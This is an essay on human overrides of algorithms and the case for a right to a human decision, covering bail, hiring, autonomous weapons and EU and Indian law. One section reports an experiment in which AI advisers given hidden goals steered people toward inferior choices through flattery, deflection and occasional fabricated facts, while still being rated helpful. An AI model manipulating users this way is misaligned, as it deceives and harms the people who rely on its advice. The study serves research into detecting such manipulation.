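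Suppose a care home uses a hiring test that predicts how long workers will stay. The test ranks one applicant low because she plans to start nursing school in a year. The manager has watched her calm a frightened resident and hires her anyway. She leaves after eleven months, as predicted. In a study of job tenure, this override counts as a mistake, and a manager who made many like it would look biased or careless. But if the home exists to look after its residents well, the test had the wrong target. To judge the override, one would have to know what the residents gained during those eleven months and whether it was worth the cost of replacing her.

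Sometimes nobody can specify a better objective for an algorithm. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that a military system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target and still miss moral reasons not to attack him. George Orwell described not shooting an enemy in the Spanish Civil War who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was clearly an enemy and a legitimate target. Wood and Rebera think that machines can't have this sensitivity, because if anyone could reduce it to rules, programmers probably would have done so. That argument seems weak now that language models respond to considerations nobody programmed one by one. Their example still holds, though, because a system whose only task is to identify combatants wouldn't use such sensitivity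 even if a machine could have it.

A *violated right* is easiest to see when the algorithm's forecast is accurate. Suppose a jury acquits a man, but the jail's software estimates a 70% chance that he will commit a crime within a year and recommends holding him. An official releases him. The release is right even if he does commit a crime, because a state that respects people's liberty doesn't keep an acquitted man in jail for something he hasn't done yet. An evaluation based on crime rates would still record it as an error. Giving liberty more weight in the software might change this recommendation, but the software would still recommend holding him if the forecast were high enough. Someone who treats his right as a constraint would release him even then.

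To illustrate *lack of legitimate authority*, suppose a county board votes after public hearings to detain defendants whose risk exceeds 30%, and the software company later lowers the threshold to 20% in a routine update. A judge who learns of the change has a good reason not to follow the recommendations it affects, even if the new threshold prevents more harm than it causes, because it was the board's job to decide how much risk the community should bear. If the board adopted the 20% threshold, the algorithm's predictions would stay the same, but the judge would no longer have this objection.

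Authority can also count against an override. If the board had chosen 20% itself, a judge who released everyone below 30% because she preferred that figure would be replacing the values of the county's elected representatives with her own. Even a sincere belief that they chose badly wouldn't justify this unless the law gave her discretion over the question. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had little such discretion. The law confined them to predicting misconduct, so it was fair to grade their overrides as predictions. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing is different, because the law allows judges to pursue several aims at once, while the algorithm's predictions often relate to only some of them. A poor record at predicting reoffending would show much less there about whether a judge's departures from the algorithm were justified.

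A defender of premise 5 could say that a really capable system would have the right target and respect everyone's rights. If it did, people would rarely have those grounds for overriding it, but they would still need a way to tell whether its target was right.

### An adviser with a hidden goal

An experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026 suggests that it is hard to notice when an AI is pursuing the wrong target, even for the person being harmed. In the experiment, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 participants considered ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be clearly the best. Participants rated the options, discussed them with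 an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

One group of participants had a neutral adviser. A second group's adviser had secret instructions that gave it 100 points if the participant ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior options and nothing for the best one. A third group's adviser had the same goal and a set of established manipulation tactics.

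The hidden goal multiplied the odds that people would prefer an inferior option by roughly 5 to 8. Yet in the purchase decisions, all three advisers would have done well in a satisfaction survey. Of the people with the neutral adviser, 97.5% called it helpful, compared with 87% of those whose adviser had only the hidden goal and 79% of those whose adviser also had the tactics.

The manipulation tactics didn't reliably make the adviser more effective, but they may have made its manipulation easier to detect. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that for purchases, 29% of people whose adviser had the tactics mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had only the goal. For emotional problems, the figure was below 10% in both groups.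 More people may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

Checking the facts would have helped only in part. A quick search would have revealed that some of the inferior products didn't exist. But in the purchase decisions, Sabour and colleagues classified only about 4% of the tactical adviser's responses as using fabricated information. The adviser relied much more on making people feel good and steering them away from the subject, so a person looking for a broken leg, a single fact that shows the advice is wrong, would often not have found one.

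The decisions were hypothetical, the advisers had access to participants' personality profiles, and nobody was acting in a professional role. A doctor might have been more suspicious or known which option was best. But these participants had an option designed to be the best, which people facing a moral question usually don't have. An algorithm's target can also be wrong without anyone hiding it, as when hospitals used predicted spending to find their sickest patients.

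### Making overrides useful

An official is more likely to override well if she forms her own view before she sees the algorithm's output, for the same reason that Priya should think before she asks a chatbot. The institution also learns how often people are right by themselves in each type of case, which is the information that learning to defer requires. The main drawback is the time this takes, which an office could limit by asking for independent judgements in a random sample of cases.

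Judging first is only a partial protection, since the farming cooperative's analysts often gave up a view they had already stated when the AI agent disagreed. If the official has to write down her first view, she and her supervisors can at least see if she later changed it and ask why.

Anyone who overrides an algorithm should record the reason and what type of reason it is. A missing fact should go to the people who maintain the algorithm, who may be able to add it. A complaint about the target should go to whoever chose it, and an objection about rights or authority to a lawyer or an elected body. Without a recorded reason, the data would show only that a human disagreed with the algorithm. Having to give a reason may also discourage people from acting on a vague bad feeling. The arithmetic suggests this would usually be an improvement, but it could discourage a few good overrides too,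 since an experienced nurse can sense that a patient is in danger before she can explain why.

Institutions then need to check how overrides turned out and tell the people who made them. This is difficult, partly because each person makes few overrides. The mid-Atlantic judges made about 110 each on average. If 60 out of 100 overrides were correct, the 95% interval for that judge's true success rate would run from about 50% to 70%, so even a good judge would be hard to distinguish from one who guessed at random. Also, about half of the overrides went against a recommendation to release, and in most of those cases nobody could observe what the defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who beat the algorithm, but could not reliably identify them. A court would therefore struggle to restrict overrides to its best judges. It would do better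 to pool many judges' overrides by the reason given and find out whether, say, those based on hospital letters are correct more often than those based on out-of-state addresses.

An audit should include cases in which the official agreed with the algorithm, because otherwise an official could avoid all scrutiny by never overriding it. Professionals already have a reason to override too rarely, since jurors are harsher on a doctor who missed something that an AI had flagged.

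Outcome figures should also not be the only test. An auditor with only these figures would see that the care home's new worker left early and that the official released a man with a high risk score. She would need to read the recorded reasons to learn that neither the manager nor the official had been trying to predict more accurately than the algorithm.

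## Whether people are owed a human decision

Suppose an algorithm has all the relevant facts and the right target, violates nobody's rights, and has been approved by an elected board. Nobody then has a good reason to override its recommendations. Premise 5 of the displacement argument is that nobody has a good reason to have a human make the decision either. Some philosophers and lawyers disagree. They think people who face jail or the loss of medical treatment should get a decision from another person, even if that person would decide exactly as the algorithm would.

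### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues for this view on the basis of human dignity. Her argument has roughly four steps:

1. Some decisions have very high stakes for one person's life, and the decider already has duties to that person, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient.
2. In these cases, respect for the person's dignity requires a moral agent to bear the weight of the decision.
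3. An AI system can't bear that weight.
4. Handing the decision to an AI system therefore fails to respect the person, even if the system decides correctly.

Step 2 relies on a distinction that the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. People earn *appraisal respect* by doing something well, as a fine tennis player does. *Recognition respect* is due to everybody because they are persons, and it means taking that fact seriously when deciding how to treat them. For Susienka, a judge shows recognition respect by endorsing a sentence as right for this particular defendant, knowing what it will do to her life. A judge who only reads out a system's conclusion doesn't do this, so rubber-stamping shows the defendant no more recognition respect than removing the judge would.

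She supports step 3 by pointing out that AI systems lack self-consciousness and emotions, and aren't vulnerable in the ways people are. She also objects that they judge people by statistics about others, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". This objection is weak. Dawes, Faust and Meehl answered a similar one with their example of Russian roulette, and a judge who distrusts defendants with out-of-state addresses is also generalising from other people.

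Step 2 is harder to assess. Suppose a judge who has sentenced people for thirty years still reads each file carefully and chooses the right sentence, which he can defend, but no longer feels anything when he announces it. His lack of feeling may be a fault, but it isn't clear that he has wronged the defendant. If he hasn't, then bearing the weight of a decision must mean endorsing it and answering for it, whatever one feels. That makes step 2 more plausible but weakens the support for step 3, because a machine's lack of emotions would no longer matter much. The argument would then depend on whether a machine can take responsibility.

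Susienka also thinks that handing over such decisions harms the people who used to make them. Judges who have to apply a law to real defendants keep having to ask whether it is just, and citizens who take part in decisions feel responsible for their society. She mentions people who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, which required Americans to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and juries that acquit because they think a law is wrong. These are good reasons to keep people involved in the courts, but they are based on what society needs, so they don't show that a defendant is owed a human decision.

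She doesn't want to forbid AI decisions altogether. She accepts that they may sometimes be the best option, and that someone from a group that the courts have mistreated might prefer an AI judge. She would let public debate settle which decisions need a human.

### Judges who could be defendants

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) base their case for human judgement on equality between citizens rather than on what goes on in a judge's mind. They argue that the people who judge should be liable to judgement themselves, a condition they call *role-reversibility*. A juror who convicts a neighbour today could be a defendant next year, and knowing this gives her a reason to take care. They also see role-reversibility as part of what makes a trial a form of self-government. A machine does not meet this condition because it will never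 stand trial.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. A designer could tell a system to give lighter sentences to first offenders who show remorse, but that might only be a more lenient rule. Still, mercy is an odd basis for a right because, as Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision*, it is generally understood as something nobody is entitled to.

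Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends in other ways. One such end is presumably to stop people from imposing harsh treatment they will never face. If legislators sent every citizen's case to the same AI judge, they would face that judge too. A well-paid human judge, however, is very unlikely ever to sit in jail because she can't afford bail. The role-reversibility argument therefore fits juries, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example, better than professional judges.

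### Reasons and answerability

One of the best arguments for AI judges is that they would treat identical cases identically. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) illustrates this argument with a study of American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%, although the cases were assigned at random. Tasioulas agrees that consistency matters but thinks that how a court reaches its decision matters too. He compares it to choosing a spouse, where people have a reason to make their own choice even if a parent would choose better.

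One of his concerns is explanation. People can plan their lives around the law only if courts decide cases because of what the law says. A machine-learning system might get the right answer for another reason. Researchers found that a program that distinguished wolves from huskies relied on whether there was snow in the picture. Software can predict the results of patent cases from facts such as the names of the judge and the law firms. A system could write a legal justification afterwards, but it would be a rationalisation if those legal reasons had played no part in the decision.

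People rationalise too, though, and Eric Posner suspects that judges do so in their written opinions. If engineers learn to trace how a model reaches its conclusions, they might verify its reasons better than anybody can verify a judge's. So the concern about explanation counts against many present systems but doesn't clearly favour humans in the long run.

Tasioulas's point about *answerability* doesn't have this weakness. A human judge commits herself to a decision and answers for it to the person it affects, and even someone who loses the case may value that. The designers and officials behind an AI system are responsible too, but for a system that handles thousands of cases rather than to a particular defendant for a particular decision. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami has reported that offenders she worked with wanted a human judge even though they knew the human might make more errors.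 Dhami would prefer the algorithm, but Tasioulas thinks the offenders are right that they would lose something without a human judge.

He also values the exchange in a trial. The defendant argues that she kept to the law, and the judge has to show that he considered her argument before rejecting it. Both use reason to work out what the same law requires.

Tasioulas leaves open whether machines should sometimes replace judges. Answerability has to be weighed against consistency and cost, and the result may differ between kinds of case. Critics can object that he compares real machines with ideal judges. He answers that human courts could at least live up to the ideal, which gives people something to hope for. That possibility may not comfort a defendant whose bail hearing lasts three minutes, but it is a reason to lengthen such hearings before deciding to abolish them.

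### The case for a better machine

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers the main grounds for a general right to a human decision and rejects them all. People are always involved in some way, because they design every algorithm and choose its data. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person steps in after the machine has assessed somebody. Huq argues that this person will often make things worse. In 2005, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked much like a simple algorithm. The differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and almost doubled in some places.

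Huq also questions whether human decisions are more dignified. A welfare applicant may have to explain her failings to a powerful stranger, who takes two minutes over her case and may dislike her. She might feel less humiliated by a machine. Huq would give her a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. The system would have to use sound data, meet industry performance standards, and comply with the law on fair procedure, privacy and equality. Somebody harmed by a bad system could demand that the government fix it, which would help everyone else it assesses.

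Insisting on human decisions can also hurt people. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding the dangerous water pipes the city was replacing. Huq reports that residents pressured the city to drop it, and that the human choices that replaced it had a far lower hit rate. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study did worse than the algorithm, so the city in that study could presumably have used it to release more defendants, whose dignity also matters, without any increase in crime or missed court dates.

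But Huq doesn't think machines are suitable for decisions with an ethical component, now or in the foreseeable future. He treats bail as mainly a matter of prediction, but someone also has to decide how much risk justifies jail and whether the defendant's mother matters. If he counts those questions as ethical, he and Susienka disagree less than they appear to. Their disagreement is clearest where officials have already settled the moral questions and only the prediction is left.

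In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) go further and argue that human discretion can itself be an affront to freedom and equality. They draw on neo-republicanism, a political theory that defines freedom as not being subject to another person's arbitrary will. On this theory, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere. The philosopher Philip Pettit suggests that free people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Someone whom the police can search on a vague "reasonable suspicion" may have to defer to them and hope for the best. An algorithm has no will of its own, and flattery doesn't affect it.

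An algorithm could still carry out the will of whoever built it. Sparks and Jayaram therefore require that the people's representatives control the system, that citizens can contest its decisions, and that it considers only factors that everyone could accept as relevant. A bank's private scoring system would fail these tests. Sparks and Jayaram also admit that many people feel uneasy about automated government, and suggest that good relationships with those in power may have some value in themselves.

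Susienka and these critics are probably thinking of different officials. An officer who can stop anyone on a hunch is a good example of domination. A judge who must hear the defendant, give reasons and face an appeal is much less like a master and much more likely to show the respect Susienka describes.

### Explanation and appeal

Perhaps a machine could make the decision as long as the person gets an explanation and can appeal to a human. Those who want a person to answer for the decision could ask for one, and everyone else would get a quick result. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had mixed up her record. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it.

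A right to appeal can increase the total number of mistakes, because people with no good case appeal too. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who object to low grades that their children deserved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a housing system refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Appeals come from 30 of those 100 and from 180 of the other 900. If the reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals and 15% of the right ones, she corrects 24 mistakes and makes 27 new ones.

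The appeals may still be a good idea. If wrongly refusing a family is twice as bad as wrongly housing one, correcting 24 refusals outweighs the 27 new mistakes. A review of the whole system might prevent more errors in the long run, as Huq hopes, but Taylor needed somewhere to live in the meantime. The two remedies are compatible, and auditors can use appeals to decide where to look.

Whether a right to appeal gives people all the respect they are due probably depends on what they stand to lose. Few people would feel degraded if a machine issued a parking fine that they could dispute by letter. But a defendant jailed by a machine who wins her appeal after a week has still spent that week in a cell without anybody deciding that she should. Many people also never appeal. If the allegations against UnitedHealth are right, nearly all the patients it refused never used their right to a human decision.

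### A defendant whom the machine would free

In the case of the woman arrested for theft, a reliable system recommends releasing her. The judge considers her job and her mother with sympathy, but he would jail her because her missed court date worries him. If the system is right that she would come back to court, a right to a human decision seems to get her a judge's respectful attention but leave her in jail for three weeks, while Huq's right would send her home.

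She would surely rather go home. If the right to a human decision belongs to her, she can give it up, which Susienka seems willing to allow. But a county couldn't let defendants choose after seeing both decisions, because they would all take the more lenient one. Defendants would have to choose between the judge and the system in advance, much as many American defendants can choose between a judge and a jury. A defendant who knew how well each performed might reasonably choose the system.

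If the defendant cannot give up her right to a human decision, defenders of that right have to say that she should stay in jail needlessly, as a sign of respect for her. That is very hard to accept. They could reply that human judgement in the courts benefits everyone, but then they would be using her for other people's benefit, which is hard to reconcile with an argument about dignity.

Another possibility is to let the system release people but require a judge to decide before anyone is jailed. This would free the woman, and anyone who was jailed would have a judge who was answerable for the decision. It also fits Blackstone's view that wrongful punishment is worse than wrongful release. But judges have duties to victims as well as defendants, and Susienka agrees that they owe victims justice and respect. If the system releases a man who then attacks his former wife, she may want to know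 who decided that he could go. A county that adopted this arrangement might therefore want a human to review releases when the police report names someone the defendant has threatened.

### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further approval from a person, and no appeal can correct a killing. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines shouldn't have the power of life and death over human beings. In his view, a person killed this way has been treated as an object, because nobody considered whether he had to die. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2016 that even enemies in war owe each other a minimum of respect, and that sending a machine to kill may fail to show it.

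The case against requiring a human decision is just as serious. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, since they don't panic or want revenge. Suppose that frightened soldiers would kill twenty civilians while capturing a town, and that autonomous weapons would kill five. It would be hard to justify the fifteen extra deaths to the victims' families on the grounds that a human should make the decision. Even Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who object to these weapons, accept that using them could be justified in such a case.

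Other critics, including the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher in 2016, doubt that autonomous weapons violate dignity in any special way. An artillery shell can't consider its victims either, and the crew who fire it may never learn who they were. A defender of the dignity argument can reply that the crew at least decided to fire at that place and time. But the crew still didn't consider whether a particular person had to die, so the dignity argument seems to rule out either a lot of ordinary warfare or very little.

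A human decision doesn't guarantee respect for dignity. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. Although a person would have made that decision, the court held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects.

Susienka's version of the argument also applies less well to war, since it depends on an existing relationship like that between judge and defendant. Limiting the number of strikes may be a stronger reason to keep humans involved. Huq accepts that requiring a person for each drone strike could have this effect, because people's time is scarce. The limit would be valuable even if machines chose their targets perfectly, since a government may kill more often when killing takes less effort.

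In November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss rules for autonomous weapons. Most wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, but the convention requires consensus. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, describes an all-night session that failed to overcome Russian objections. The countries agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. The countries have not agreed that the rules will be binding, or that a human must approve each attack.

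### What the law requires

Courts have been more willing to insist on human decisions. Stern (2024), an Australian appeal judge, writes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* that most jurisdictions seem to believe strongly that AI shouldn't replace judicial decisions, at least for now. Laws based on this belief impose quite different duties.

The best-known provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human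 intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Human review is supposed to be meaningful, but Huq notes that the GDPR doesn't define meaningful review.

A lender could once have argued that Article 22 of the GDPR didn't apply because an employee signed each refusal, but the Court of Justice limited that argument in its December 2023 ruling on Schufa's credit scores. The GDPR doesn't cover the police and criminal courts when they prosecute crimes. The EU has a separate law for that.

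Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human supervision of "high-risk" systems, including many used in courts, hiring, lending and welfare. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. This doesn't give people a right to a human decision, because one person could supervise a system that decides thousands of cases. For courts, the Act's preamble adds that the final decision must remain a human one. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most of these uses.

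The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider a risk score at sentencing, but may not treat it as the determining factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. The judge must have other grounds, though a judge who relies heavily on the score can usually find some.

India has proposed the strictest rules of this group. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026) quotes draft regulations that the Supreme Court published for consultation in June 2026, under which AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment". The regulations would bar courts from using AI to decide cases or pass sentence, and from using AI scores for bail, reoffending or a witness's credibility, even as advice. No authority could relax these bans. Indian courts have more than 56 million cases waiting, so a human decision can take years or decades. For a prisoner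 awaiting trial, such a delay may be worse than a decision by a machine. The draft does allow AI for tasks such as scheduling, translation and legal research, which could shorten the wait while judges still make the decisions.

### Whether human oversight protects people

A law can require a person to take part in a decision without making that person's judgement count. Green (2021) reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Green also found that the policies can then do harm, because an agency may use a poor algorithm and defend it by pointing to the human who checks it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral considerations that algorithms can't yet handle, but also that people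 often perform badly when they review what algorithms produce.

In an experiment published by the European Commission's research centre in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with the help of an AI system. Some got recommendations from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair, and both groups were about equally likely to follow them. A fair system therefore protected applicants better than a human check on an unfair one, which supports Huq's preference for fixing the machine.

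The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County and the judge in Dane County often resisted the algorithm, and they had information that it lacked. The professionals in the Commission's experiment may have had trouble noticing discrimination because it is a pattern across many applicants, and each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. An auditor with a thousand files could easily find a pattern that is hard to see one file at a time.

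Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, and would then put the evidence to public review. A court could collect some of that evidence by adding invented files that contain deliberately bad recommendations to a judge's real ones, much as airports test their staff with images of weapons in luggage. If the judge approved most of the bad recommendations, real defendants in that court would probably not be getting a human decision, even though a human had signed every order.
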